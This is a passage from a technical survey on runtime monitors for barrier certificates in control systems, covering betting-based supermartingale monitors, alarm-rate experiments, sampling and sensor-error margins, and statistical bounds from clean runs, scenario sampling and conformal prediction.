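A better bet can't remove this problem completely, because a certificate with B(x₀) = 0.1 allows up to 10% of runs to become unsafe. A monitor that raised an alarm in every unsafe run could have a false-alarm rate of 10% when the certificate is valid, twice the permitted 5%. A monitor that tests only the certificate therefore has to let some unsafe runs pass without an alarm.

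### The adaptive bet

Cao and colleagues' main rule adjusts the bet to recent increments. The monitor keeps two running sums, one of the increments and one of their squares:

Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + δₜ and Qₜ = γQₜ₋₁ + δₜ².

The forgetting factor γ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of older increments. The proposed bet is S/Q, or 0 if S is negative. This ratio approximates the bet that would have made the score grow fastest in the recent past. For small λδ, the logarithm of 1 + λδ is about λδ − λ²δ²/2. Summing this over past increments gives λS − λ²Q/2, which is largest at λ = S/Q.

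The bet is then capped at 1/B(xₜ), which keeps the score non-negative, and at a constant U, which prevents extreme bets when B is close to 0. In the main experiments, γ is 0.92 and U is 100. Neither setting affects the false-alarm guarantee, because M remains a supermartingale for any bet that is chosen from past observations and does not exceed 1/B(xₜ).

Without forgetting (γ = 1), the increments add up to B(xₜ) − B(x₀). If B falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then climbs to 0.4, the sum is still −0.1 at the end, so the monitor places no bets during the whole climb. With γ = 0.92, an increment loses half its weight after about eight steps, and the monitor soon starts betting on the climb.

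The adaptive bet can also accumulate evidence that would cancel out under direct monitoring. Suppose B repeatedly climbs from 0.1 to 0.2 and falls back. Under direct monitoring, the score returns to 1 after every cycle. A monitor that bet the maximum during each climb and nothing during each fall would double its score every cycle and raise an alarm during the fifth climb. This evidence is valid because the drift condition must hold at every safe state. If past observations can be used to predict when B will rise, the condition fails at the states where it rises. The adaptive rule is slower than this monitor because it detects each climb only after it has begun.

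But the first cap also limits how much evidence the adaptive rule can accumulate. When B rises, the largest permitted bet multiplies the score M by the same ratio. If B rises at every step from B(x₀) to 1, the score can't exceed 1/B(x₀) under any betting rule with this cap. With B(x₀) = 0.1, it ends at 10 or less, below the threshold of 20. The adaptive bet, like the direct one, can therefore miss a system that moves straight toward the unsafe set.

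The monitor can safely bet more if there is a known limit on how far B can fall in one step. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target and moves 0.01 units forwards or backwards at each step. The certificate B is the distance to the target, and its expected value must fall by 0.005 per step. If the only known limit were that the distance can't become negative, the monitor could bet at most 0.1 at the start. Using the known step size, Giacobbe and colleagues allow bets of up to 50.

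### A boundary that changes over the episode

If an episode lasts at most K steps, the designers can make the alarm threshold depend on time. Cao and colleagues use

M ≥ a^(K−t)/α,

where a is a positive constant. With a = 1, this is the constant threshold 1/α. With a > 1, the threshold starts higher and falls to 1/α at the end, so an early alarm needs more evidence. With a < 1, it starts lower and rises to 1/α.

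The false-alarm bound follows from the gambler's argument with a different target at each step. Let pₛ be the probability that the first alarm comes at step s under a valid certificate. The score at that moment is at least a^(K−s)/α, and its expected value on stopping is at most 1. Therefore

p₁a^(K−1) + p₂a^(K−2) + … + p_K ≤ α.

If a ≥ 1, every weight up to step t is at least a^(K−t), so the probability of a false alarm by step t is at most α/a^(K−t). If a < 1, the smallest weight is a^(K−1), and the bound for the whole episode is the smaller of α/a^(K−1) and 1.

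The experiments describe the boundary by K · ln a, the logarithm of the ratio between the initial and final thresholds. For K = 400 and α = 5%, the three settings are:

| K · ln a | Threshold at the start | Halfway | At the end | False-alarm bound by halfway | For the whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 20 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1,092 | 148 | 20 | 0.7% | 5% |

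Cao and colleagues use the last setting by default because, they say, it ignores brief disturbances early in a run. It lowers the early false-alarm rate, but the guarantee for the whole episode is the same as with a constant threshold. Its threshold is never below 20, so it can't raise an alarm that the constant threshold would miss, or raise one earlier.

Cao and colleagues show that if a fixed boundary is below 1/α at any step, some supermartingale crosses it with probability greater than α. For example, a score could stay at 1 until that step and then jump either exactly to the boundary or to 0. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* derives lower thresholds using knowledge about the particular process, which is unavailable when monitoring an unknown system.

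### Alarm rates under valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues tested both betting rules on two valid and two invalid certificates. For each certificate, they sampled 1,000 starting states and simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each state, with α = 5%.

System 1 is the one-variable system described above. System 2 is an oscillator with two state variables and a polynomial certificate. An optimiser constructed this certificate along with a proof that it satisfies the conditions. A disturbance added to System 2 from step 100 onwards makes the certificate invalid. System 3 is another oscillator, with a neural policy and a neural barrier function trained on samples. For both invalid certificates, the drift condition fails at a state found by calculation. In the disturbed System 2, for example, B is 0.1986 at one state and its expected next value is 0.2032.

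They report the highest alarm rate, which is the largest share of runs from any single starting state that raise an alarm, and the share of abnormal starts, which is the proportion of starting states whose alarm rate exceeds the theoretical bound. The bound is 13.6% for K · ln a = −1 and 5% otherwise.

| System | K · ln a | Direct: abnormal starts | Direct: highest alarm rate | Adaptive: abnormal starts | Adaptive: highest alarm rate |
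|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 (valid) | −1 | 0% | 11.4% | 0% | 3.5% |
| | 0 | 0% | 4.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| | 4 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| System 2 (valid) | all three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| System 2, disturbed (invalid) | −1 | 18.1% | 100% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
| | 0 | 18.1% | 100% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| | 4 | 17.9% | 100% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| System 3 (invalid) | −1 | 28.4% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 99.8% |
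| | 0 | 24.0% | 69.4% | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| | 4 | 23.8% | 69.4% | 78.4% | 95.1% |

Under valid certificates, all the rates stayed within their bounds, as the theorem requires. System 2 produced no alarms, so only System 1 really tests this. Even in System 1, B never exceeds 0.6, so direct monitoring can raise a false alarm only from starting states within about 0.17 of zero.

Under invalid certificates, the adaptive monitor flagged far more starting states as abnormal than direct monitoring did. Direct monitoring did best where B(x₀) was tiny. In the disturbed System 2, it raised an alarm in every run from starting states with B(x₀) = 0.001, because B only has to reach 0.02 to trigger one. It did poorly elsewhere, partly because B falls for many steps before the disturbance begins. If B falls to a tenth of its initial value, the direct score falls to 0.1, and B must then rise 200-fold to trigger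 an alarm. The adaptive monitor mostly stops betting during the fall, so it keeps its score. Cao and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of several fixed betting rules, but no average flagged more than 22.4% of starting states.

The advantage of the adaptive bet depends on its settings. With γ = 1, it raised far fewer alarms on both invalid systems. On the disturbed System 2, its alarm rate exceeded 5% only if U was at least 100, whereas on System 3 any U of about 13 or more was enough. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing U by testing several values, but this requires examples of invalid certificates that resemble the failure one hopes to detect. Episodes must also be long enough. On System 3, the score took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and episodes of 100 steps produced no alarms.

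A starting state counts as abnormal if more than 5% of its 1,000 runs trigger an alarm, so the monitor could raise no alarm in nine out of ten runs from some of these states. A 79.9% share of abnormal starts therefore does not mean that the monitor detects the invalid certificate in 79.9% of runs. Over all million runs, with the default boundary, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in 47.27% on the disturbed System 2 and in 46.69% on System 3.

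In a real deployment, a drone may never start from exactly the same state twice, so its operators get only one run from each starting state and can't calculate an alarm rate for it. Without that rate, they can't tell whether a start is abnormal. They see only whether the alarm sounded, and in these experiments an invalid certificate triggered it in fewer than half of the runs.

### How long detection takes

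Giacobbe and colleagues developed a similar monitor for a broader class of certificates, including ones for reaching a target. Their false-alarm theorem limits the probability of an alarm while the drift condition has held at every step of the run so far, even if the certificate is invalid in states the system has not visited.

They also calculate how many observations are enough to detect a violation. They scale each increment, after subtracting the allowed drift, so that it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose its expected value is at least ε at every step and the monitor always bets ε/2. If the monitor has capital ρ when the violation begins, it raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − β within

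(8/ε²) · ln(1/(αρβ))

observations. With α = β = 5%, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this is about 5,350 observations. Halving ε quadruples the number. These are upper limits, but the experiments show the same difficulty with weak violations. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller by 20%, all three versions of their monitor detected the change in all 50 runs. With a reduction of 5%, the drift condition failed at every step, but the three versions detected it in only 12 to 19 of the 50 runs, which lasted up to 32,768 observations.

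The formula depends on ρ because a monitor that has lost its capital on earlier bets takes longer to recover. The proposed monitor therefore keeps part of its initial capital in reserve and uses it to open new accounts at regular intervals. The total capital starts at 1 and only the reserve funds the new accounts, so Ville's inequality applies to the total.

The three versions differ in how they use past increments to choose a bet. One weights them equally, one favours recent increments, and one favours increments that began near the current state. On three control systems with various disturbances, the third version detected violations in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for equal weights and 28.2% for recent increments. In two of these systems, the condition failed only in certain regions, so earlier visits to a region were the best guide. Cao and colleagues' forgetting factor depends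 only on how recent an increment is, so it might miss a fault in a region that the system rarely visits.

### Error control across episodes

Cao and colleagues reset the score to 1 at the start of each episode, so the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each episode separately. If every episode had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in 100 independent episodes would be 99%. The highest rate for the adaptive bet on System 1 with a constant threshold was 0.9%, and at that rate the probability would still be about 60%.

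To limit the total, the designers can divide α among the episodes. The probability of any false alarm is at most the sum of the individual limits, even if the episodes are not independent. For 100 episodes, each could have a limit of 0.05%, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 2,000. If the number of episodes is unknown, the limit for episode r can be α/2^r. These limits never add up to more than α, but the threshold doubles with each episode and exceeds 20,000 by the tenth. The monitor becomes less sensitive as the machine ages, which is when its dynamics are most likely to have changed.

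The monitor can also carry the score over from one episode to the next. While the certificate is valid, every factor in every episode has an expected value of at most 1, so the product over all episodes is still a supermartingale. The constant threshold of 20 then applies over the machine's whole life, and weak evidence from many short runs can add up. The monitor must leave out the jump in B when a new episode starts from a different state, because the policy did not cause it. Losses also carry over, so after many episodes of losing bets the monitor could respond slowly to a new fault unless it keeps some capital in reserve. Cao and colleagues mention such constructions but tested only the version that resets.

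## What the monitor misses between samples and through sensor error

A monitor reads the state only at intervals, and each reading is an estimate. The four approaches treat the motion between readings differently. In the barrier-based Simplex architecture, a bound on the Taylor remainder can cover the whole control period, and the lookahead monitor encloses every state the system could pass through before the next verdict. CertPM tests only the sampled states. Cao and colleagues use a discrete-time model, which leaves out the motion between time steps. Their certificate bounds the probability of being unsafe at a time step, so a drone could clip a wall between two steps without contradicting it. If the drone can move only a limited distance in one step, the designers can close this gap by enlarging the unsafe set by that distance.

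### How far B can fall in one period

Suppose the cart coasts towards the wall at 8 m/s from 10 m away, and the monitor samples every 0.5 seconds. At the first sample, B = 2 because the cart needs 8 m to stop and has 2 m to spare. At the second, B = −2 because the cart still needs 8 m but is only 6 m from the wall. Its last chance to brake and stop before the wall came halfway between the two samples. Faster sampling shortens this gap but does not eliminate it. With samples every 0.1 seconds, B goes from 0.4 at one sample to −0.4 at the next, so the monitor still misses the crossing.

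The remedy is to raise the alarm while B is still large enough that it can't reach 0 before the next sample. The worst the policy can do is full throttle, here an acceleration of a = 4 m/s² towards the wall. In a period of length Δt the cart then covers vΔt + aΔt²/2. Its speed rises to v + aΔt, so its braking distance grows from v²/(2a) to (v + aΔt)²/(2a), which is again an increase of vΔt + aΔt²/2. B loses both amounts:

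fall in B ≤ 2vΔt + aΔt².

At 8 m/s with samples every 0.1 seconds, the margin is 1.64 m. A monitor that triggers full braking whenever B is below 1.64 m does not brake the coasting cart at B = 2 m. It triggers braking at the next sample, where B = 1.2 m, and the cart stops 1.2 m from the wall. With samples every 0.5 seconds, the margin is 9 m and the monitor triggers braking at the start. Δt includes any delay before the brakes respond.

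This margin depends on what the cart can do, so it holds for every policy, but it is larger than most policies need. When the cart coasts, B falls by only 0.8 m in a tenth of a second, about half of what the margin allows for.

### The error of the finite-difference check

CertPM's flow check replaces dB/dt at the sampled state xₙ with its average over the period. Yu and colleagues bound the difference between the two by

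ε = ½Δt(C_B L_f + C_f L_B)C_f.

They describe the constants loosely. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, define the same four exactly:

- C_f is the highest speed at which the state can move, the largest size of f;
- L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f, the most the velocity can change per unit of distance between states;
- C_B is the largest size of the gradient of B;
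- L_B is the Lipschitz constant of that gradient (not of B itself).

The formula follows because dB/dt is the gradient of B multiplied by the velocity. Between two states a distance r apart, the velocity changes by at most L_f r and the gradient by at most L_B r. The gradient's magnitude is at most C_B and the velocity's is at most C_f, so dB/dt changes by at most (C_B L_f + C_f L_B)r. In s seconds the state moves at most C_f s, and the average of s over the period is Δt/2, which gives the factor ½.

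For the cart at full throttle, B falls by 1.64 in 0.1 seconds, so its estimated rate of change is −16.4. The true rate at the start is −2v = −16, so the estimate is off by 0.4. For speeds up to 8.4 m/s, the constants are about C_f = 9.3, L_f = 1, C_B = 2.3 and L_B = 0.25, which gives an error bound ε of about 2.2. The bound is about five times the actual error because it is calculated by multiplying worst-case sizes without accounting for their directions.

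Rickard and colleagues use a similar margin, without the ½, when they train a barrier function on sampled runs. The finite differences must satisfy their limit with at least this margin to spare, which ensures that the condition also holds between samples. The margin depends on the network's gradient, which changes during training, so they either recompute the margin as training proceeds or use the worst case over all permitted networks. For a jet engine model with two state variables, 1,000 runs were enough to conclude with 99% confidence that a new run would break the conditions at any time, including between samples, with a probability of at most about 1.5%.

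### Violated, satisfied or undecided

Let q be the estimate of dB/dt plus B(xₙ). The true value of dB/dt + B at xₙ lies within ε of q, so there are three possible verdicts at a state where B is at least 0:

- violated, if q < −ε;
- satisfied, if q ≥ ε;
- undecided, if q lies in between.

For the coasting cart at 8 m/s with samples every 0.1 seconds, ε is about 1.7 and q = B − 8. The verdict is therefore undecided while B is between 6.3 and 9.7, which corresponds to the cart being between 14.3 and 17.7 m from the wall. At 17 m, for example, the flow condition holds by a margin of 1, but the verdict is still undecided. Halving the sampling period halves the width of this band.

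CertPM has no undecided verdict and passes the state whenever q is at least 0. If B(xₙ) is positive and the readings are exact, an alarm still proves a violation within the period, but a pass does not prove that the flow condition held throughout it. Suppose the cart is 18 m from the wall at 8 m/s, so B = 10, and the policy accelerates fully for 0.05 seconds and then brakes fully for 0.05 seconds. B falls by 0.81, the estimate of dB/dt is −8.1, and q = 1.9, so CertPM raises no alarm. Yet at the start of the period dB/dt is −16, and the flow condition fails by 6.

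In this example the error is far larger than 1.7 because the policy changed its action abruptly. The constant L_f describes the closed-loop system, so it must account for the policy as well as the physics. If the policy can switch from throttle to brakes within a few centimetres of travel, L_f is very large and almost every verdict near the limit is undecided.

When the dynamics are wholly unknown, nobody can compute ε, because C_f and L_f are limits over all states in a region and recorded runs show only the fastest motion and sharpest change so far. For any finite list of samples, some system passes through all of them and misbehaves in between. Yu and colleagues assume that f is Lipschitz continuous but not that anyone knows the constant. They conclude that sufficiently short intervals give good precision, but the required length depends on the unknown constants. Engineers often know a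 top speed or a maximum thrust, which helps with C_f, and they can bound the policy's contribution to L_f from its weights. They still have to estimate the contribution of the unknown physics. Rickard and colleagues also estimated their Lipschitz constants, so their guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

### Sampled-data barrier functions

Control engineers meet the same gap when they build controllers. A digital controller reads the state, computes an action and holds it until the next reading, an arrangement known as a sampled-data system. An action that satisfies the flow condition at the reading may violate it before the next one. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, therefore require

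dB/dt ≥ −α(B) + ν

at each reading, where ν is large enough to cover the rest of the period. They measure the cost in caution in two ways. The controller margin is ν itself, and a larger ν demands stronger action. The physical margin is the largest value of B at which the rule already forbids B to fall, so it measures how much of the certified set the system may be unable to use.

Their least cautious rule uses a limit η on how fast dB/dt can fall while the action is held constant. In its most permissive form the rule is

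dB/dt ≥ −B/Δt + ½ηΔt.

The proof is short. After s seconds, B has changed by at least s times its initial rate, minus ½ηs². Inserting the rule gives

B(s) ≥ B(0) · (1 − s/Δt) + ½ηs(Δt − s),

and neither term is negative at any moment from 0 to Δt. For the cart, η is 8 m/s². At full throttle and 8 m/s, with Δt = 0.1, the rule demands B ≥ 1.64, exactly the margin derived above. Coasting needs only B ≥ 0.84. If the monitor knows the action, it can demand less than it must when it assumes the worst. It can also apply the rule as soon as the policy chooses the action, while CertPM has to wait for the next sample. The price is a model that predicts dB/dt.

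Breeden and colleagues compared four ways of computing the margin on a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The physical margins below are for the most favourable choice of α.

| Basis of the margin | Controller margin at 0.1 s | Physical margin at 0.1 s | at 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the Lipschitz constants (earlier work) | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 |
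| Lipschitz constants times the period | 570 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Largest change over the reachable states | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| Second derivative of B | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

The earliest formula is sound but useless at this sampling rate. Making the sampling period ten times shorter reduces the physical margin a hundredfold under the second-derivative rule, but only tenfold under the two rules above it in the table. The vehicle could pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide only under the second-derivative rule.

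A margin can also leave the controller without any permitted action. Breeden and colleagues prove that this never happens if some action always satisfies the ordinary condition with a fixed amount to spare and the sampling period is short enough. The cart has no such action at B = 0, where even full braking only keeps B constant. Below B = 0.04 the rule forbids every action, including the full braking that would save the cart, so the monitor needs a separate instruction to brake in that case.

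*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) avoids derivatives. The controller predicts B at the next reading and requires it to exceed the usual lower limit by a margin δ, chosen so that the system is also safe between readings. With δ = 0 and a limit of 0.9 · B, this is the inequality that CertPM tests every 0.1 seconds, though CertPM tests it only once the next reading has arrived.

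Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, choose not to guarantee safety between samples. They call a system "practically safe" if its state at the sampling times stays as close to the safe set as the designers like, provided they sample fast enough. They argue that safety margins for the time between samples depend on constants that are hard to estimate, and that overestimates make the controller very cautious. Reducing the caution takes extremely high sampling rates, which may be impractical and may excite vibrations that the model leaves out. They also argue that at high rates a violation between samples can be inconsequential, or even undetectable. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) also allows small violations, and shows that the system stays in a slightly larger set if the error from holding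 the action between samples is small. Allowing small violations is reasonable if the safe set includes a buffer around the real danger, but not if the edge of the set is itself the danger, such as a wall.

### Distance to a violation

A much smaller margin is enough for judging a recorded run. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) replace the yes-or-no verdict with the robustness degree, a number that measures how far the signal can be perturbed before the verdict changes. If the requirement is that the system never enters the unsafe set, the robustness degree is the smallest distance to that set during the run. If the signal can't move by more than the robustness degree between samples, the verdict for the samples also holds for the continuous signal.

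Suppose the cart's top speed is 10 m/s and the monitor samples every 0.1 seconds. Every moment is within 0.05 seconds of a sample, so the cart is never more than 0.5 m from a recorded position. If all recorded positions are more than 0.5 m from the wall, the cart never touched it. If one of them is only 0.4 m away, this bound can't rule out contact between samples. Requirements with deadlines, such as that a signal recover within two seconds, also need enough samples before each deadline.

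The same reasoning applies to B. If dB/dt changes by at most η per second, B can't dip more than ηΔt²/8 below the straight line between two samples. With η = 8 and Δt = 0.1, that is 1 cm, so if B is at least 1 cm at both samples, the cart could still have stopped at any point between them. Guaranteeing that it will still be able to stop at the next sample takes a margin of 1.64 m.

### Errors in the state estimate

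Robustness margins can also account for sensor error. If the position sensor is off by up to 0.2 m, the recorded positions must be more than 0.7 m from the wall instead of 0.5 m.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, apply this idea to the flow condition. Their controller receives a measurement y, such as a camera image, from which a learned model estimates the state. The true state is unknown, but it lies within a known distance e(y) of the estimate. Ideally, the chosen action would satisfy the flow condition at every state that could have produced the measurement. This is hard to check, so they evaluate the condition at the estimate and demand a surplus:

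dB/dt + α(B) ≥ e(y) · (L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|).

Here L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the part of dB/dt that doesn't depend on the action, L₂ that of α(B), and L₃ that of the action's influence on dB/dt. The surplus grows with the size of the action because misestimating the effect of a larger action can cause a larger error in dB/dt.

Suppose the cart's speed is known to be exactly 8 m/s, but its estimated distance of 10 m may be wrong by up to 0.5 m. A position error changes neither the speed nor the effect of the brakes, so L₁ and L₃ are 0. B changes by 1 m per metre of distance, so L₂ = 1 and the surplus is 0.5. The condition −8(1 − u/4) + 2 ≥ 0.5 gives u ≥ 3.25 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² for an exact position. If the speed could also be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s, checking the worst combination of errors directly gives a minimum u of about 3.47 m/s².

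The theorem has conditions that a drone in a city may not meet. The measurement must determine the state uniquely, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where another drone is hidden behind a building. The controller must also react continuously, so a digital controller needs a margin for the time between samples in addition to the surplus for sensor error. Dean and colleagues note that when no action satisfies the condition, engineers often let the optimiser violate it at a penalty, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

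Sensor error is worse for CertPM because its flow check divides the change in B by Δt. If each value of B can be off by e, the estimate of dB/dt can be off by 2e/Δt. For example, when the cart is coasting at 8 m/s and is 20 m from the wall, B = 12 and the flow condition holds with a margin of 4. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 m at one sample and understates it by 0.5 m at the next, the estimate of dB/dt is −18 instead of −8 and q is −5.5, so CertPM raises a false alarm.

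Sampling faster, which Yu and colleagues suggest for precision, makes this worse. At full throttle, the error from the finite period is 4Δt, and an error of 1 cm in B adds at most 0.02/Δt. The total is at most 0.6 with samples every 0.1 seconds and about 2 with samples every 0.01 seconds. The bound is smallest, about 0.57, at a period of about 0.07 seconds. Averaging over several samples would reduce the effect of random noise but delay the alarm.

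### Perception without a known error bound

All these corrections require a bound on the error, and a learned perception system may not have one. The largest error measured on 10,000 labelled images does not bound the error on the next image, which may show a situation missing from the test set.

If the assumed limit on sensor error is wrong, the monitor can report an unsafe state as safe. Suppose the designers allow for an error of at most 0.5 m, but in low sun the camera system places the wall 3 m too far away. The cart is 7 m from the wall at 8 m/s and can no longer stop in time, since B = −1. The monitor receives a distance of 10 m, computes B = 2 and, after subtracting 0.5, still finds a margin of 1.5 m. A constant error also cancels in the finite difference, so the estimated dB/dt is correct and successive readings look consistent. If the policy relies on the same camera system, the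 same error affects it at the same time. An independent distance sensor could reveal the error, but further checks of B using the same estimates could not.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) uses a barrier-based filter to keep a robot arm away from a hazard. The arm's learned policy turns camera images and instructions into movements, and the filter corrects each movement. The system locates the hazard from colour and depth images at the start and then tracks it by camera. The filter runs 20 times a second, but the system updates the hazard's position only at every fifth step. Agarwal concludes that each step satisfies the barrier conditions only for the latest estimated position, with no guarantee in continuous time, and treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

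In simulations with six patterns of hazard motion, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. A physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The remaining collisions can't all be attributed to sampling and perception, because the filter does not cover the elbow and upper arm, and it executes the policy's original action when no correction satisfies all the conditions.

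Error from movement between samples would be easier to remove than sensor error. The simulated hazards moved at 50 mm per second, so they travelled at most 12.5 mm between regular updates, and enlarging the protected region by that much would account for the movement. But when the tracker rejects a measurement as implausible, it keeps the last accepted position while it searches for the hazard, and the error grows until the search ends. The initial estimate of the hazard's shape has no stated error limit either. Agarwal writes that bounds on perception error, sampled-data barrier conditions and a term for the hazard's velocity would give stronger guarantees.

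## What a run without an alarm shows

If a monitor raises no alarm and missed no violations between samples or through sensor error, the barrier conditions held throughout the run. The invariance proof then implies that the system stayed out of the unsafe set. But a monitor that only checks whether the system is in the unsafe set could have established this without a barrier function.

A barrier function can prove future safety only if its conditions also hold at states the system has not yet visited. If engineers verified the certificate before deployment, their proof covers those states, and a run without an alarm shows that the machine has matched the model so far. The lookahead monitor also proves the conditions at unvisited states, but only up to its horizon. CertPM and the betting monitor check only visited states, so conclusions about other states require further assumptions.

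### A fault that most runs miss

Suppose the cart always starts 20 m from the wall, at a speed drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 m/s. The learned policy brakes fully below 9.9 m/s but coasts above that speed, because no training run went that fast. The barrier function is again B = d − v²/(2a) with a = 4 m/s².

B is at least 7.5 at every start, so the initial condition holds. Below 9.9 m/s, full braking keeps B constant, all the checks pass, and the cart stops at least 7.7 m from the wall. Above 9.9 m/s, B starts below 7.8 and falls by at least 9.9 per second, so the flow condition fails immediately. The cart hits the wall about two seconds later.

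Only one start in a hundred is above 9.9 m/s, so 100 runs have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing the fault. If they miss it, their records will look the same as if the policy braked at every speed and the certificate were valid. Sampling faster would not help, because the slower runs never enter the faulty region. For the same reason, the 1,200 observations in one drone flight are not 1,200 independent tests.

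When the monitor finds no more violations, Yu and colleagues conclude that the policy and certificate "have been repaired", although they claim no guarantee. In the cart example, they could conclude this while one start in a hundred still leads to a crash.

### Counting clean runs

The simplest such assumption is that all runs, past and future, start independently from the same distribution. Let p be the probability that a run fails. The probability that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

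p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were larger than this, n clean runs would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Engineers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses. It is not the probability that this particular policy is safe enough.

By this rule, 300 clean runs support a failure probability of at most 1%, and 50 clean runs, the number in the drone tests, would support a bound of only 6%. The neural controller in the microgrid study had no violations in 100 random runs, which supports a bound of 3%, but a targeted search then found dangerous faults. To show that at most one run in a million fails, engineers need about 3 million clean runs. With two-minute drone flights, that is more than 11 years of continuous flying. Simulation is faster, but the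 bound then applies only to the simulated drone.

If one of the n runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The same rule applies whether a failure means a collision or an alarm, so when no run fails, the barrier function does not improve the bound.

The bound applies only to runs of the same length and to a policy that was fixed before the runs began. Retraining on flagged states produces a new policy, so the count of runs restarts from zero. If engineers retrain and retest ten times, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a policy that is worse than the bound, the chance that at least one such policy passes can reach 40%. Limiting the chance to 0.5% per test keeps the total below 5% but raises the bound to 5.3/n.

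### Certificates fitted to sampled data

Clean data are weaker evidence for a barrier function that an optimiser fitted to those same data. The scenario approach corrects for this. Engineers draw N independent states and search for a function that meets the barrier conditions at all of them. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give a sufficient sample size for convex problems, such as fitting the coefficients of a polynomial:

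N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + v + 1).

Here v is the number of coefficients, ε is the permitted probability that a newly drawn state violates the conditions, and β is the probability that the sample was misleading and the true violation rate exceeds ε. With 20 coefficients and ε = 1%, about 4,800 samples are enough for β = 5%, and about 8,800 for β = 10⁻¹⁰. This much higher confidence therefore takes less than twice as many samples, but halving ε doubles the number.

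A violation rate of 1% among states can mean a much higher rate among runs. If the violating states form a narrow band that every route crosses, every run violates the conditions. Samari and colleagues also warn that the guarantee allows rare but critical violations, since no finite sample can reduce ε to zero.

*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) samples whole runs instead of states, so its bound applies directly to the next run. The method also works when the certificate is a neural network, which has too many weights for the formula above. The bound depends on how many of the runs shaped the certificate. During training, the algorithm keeps a list of influential runs, and training on those runs alone would produce the same network. If a few runs determine the certificate, the others act almost like fresh tests. When the network can't satisfy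 the conditions on all runs, the algorithm discards some and adds those to the list, which weakens the bound.

The table compares this bound with the one from simply counting unsafe runs. Each row uses 1,000 runs and a confidence of 99.999%.

| System | Bound from the certificate | Bound from counting |
|---|---|---|
| Two state variables, always safe | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Eight state variables, always safe | 1.9% | 1.1% |
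| Two state variables, some runs unsafe | 38.7% | 3.8% |

The certificate's bound did not get worse with more state variables, which is the method's main advantage. But counting unsafe runs gave a tighter bound on the risk in every case. In the third system, only 1.3% of new runs were unsafe, far below the certificate's bound of 38.7%. Counting is the better choice for anyone who only wants to know how often the system fails. A certificate is worth training for the function it provides, which a monitor can evaluate during a run or engineers can use to design a controller.

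Lipschitz bounds can remove the permitted violations. If the quantity in a barrier condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the condition holds with a margin at samples that are dense enough, then it holds at every state. This is the same proof that a grid provides. Samari and colleagues consider the approach mainly suitable for simulators because it needs so many separate runs.

Rickard and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that combines random samples with a Lipschitz bound. On a motor with two state variables, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes to show with 99% confidence that the system is always safe. Their own method needed 1,000 runs and less than a second to show, with the same confidence, the weaker result that at most 1% of runs violate the certificate. On a system with four state variables, even 10¹⁹ samples would have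 given the earlier method a guaranteed confidence of only 10⁻³⁰.

The Lipschitz guarantee also depends on the value of L. In the cart example, the policy jumps from full braking to coasting at 9.9 m/s, so no finite L exists. A trained network might replace the jump with a steep slope, which has a finite but very large L. Engineers who estimated L from runs below 9.9 m/s would miss the slope, and their guarantee would be wrong. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) instead assumes that engineers know the dynamics and only have to sample the disturbances.

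If engineers know that the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and action, a single noise-free run can determine that function everywhere. The run needs as many linearly independent state-action pairs as there are state and action variables, so 11 steps can be enough for eight state variables and three actions. The engineers could then try to verify the certificate at states no run has visited. The linearity assumption is strong, and it does not hold for a drone that tilts to steer.

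### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the error of a forecast without a model of how the errors arise. A runtime monitor can use this bound to decide how much room to leave around a predicted trajectory.

Suppose engineers record 99 runs and measure the distance between a predictor's one-second forecast and the drone's true position in each. The 95th smallest error is 0.4 m. If the next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of the 100 runs carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that its error is at most 0.4 m is therefore at least 95%.

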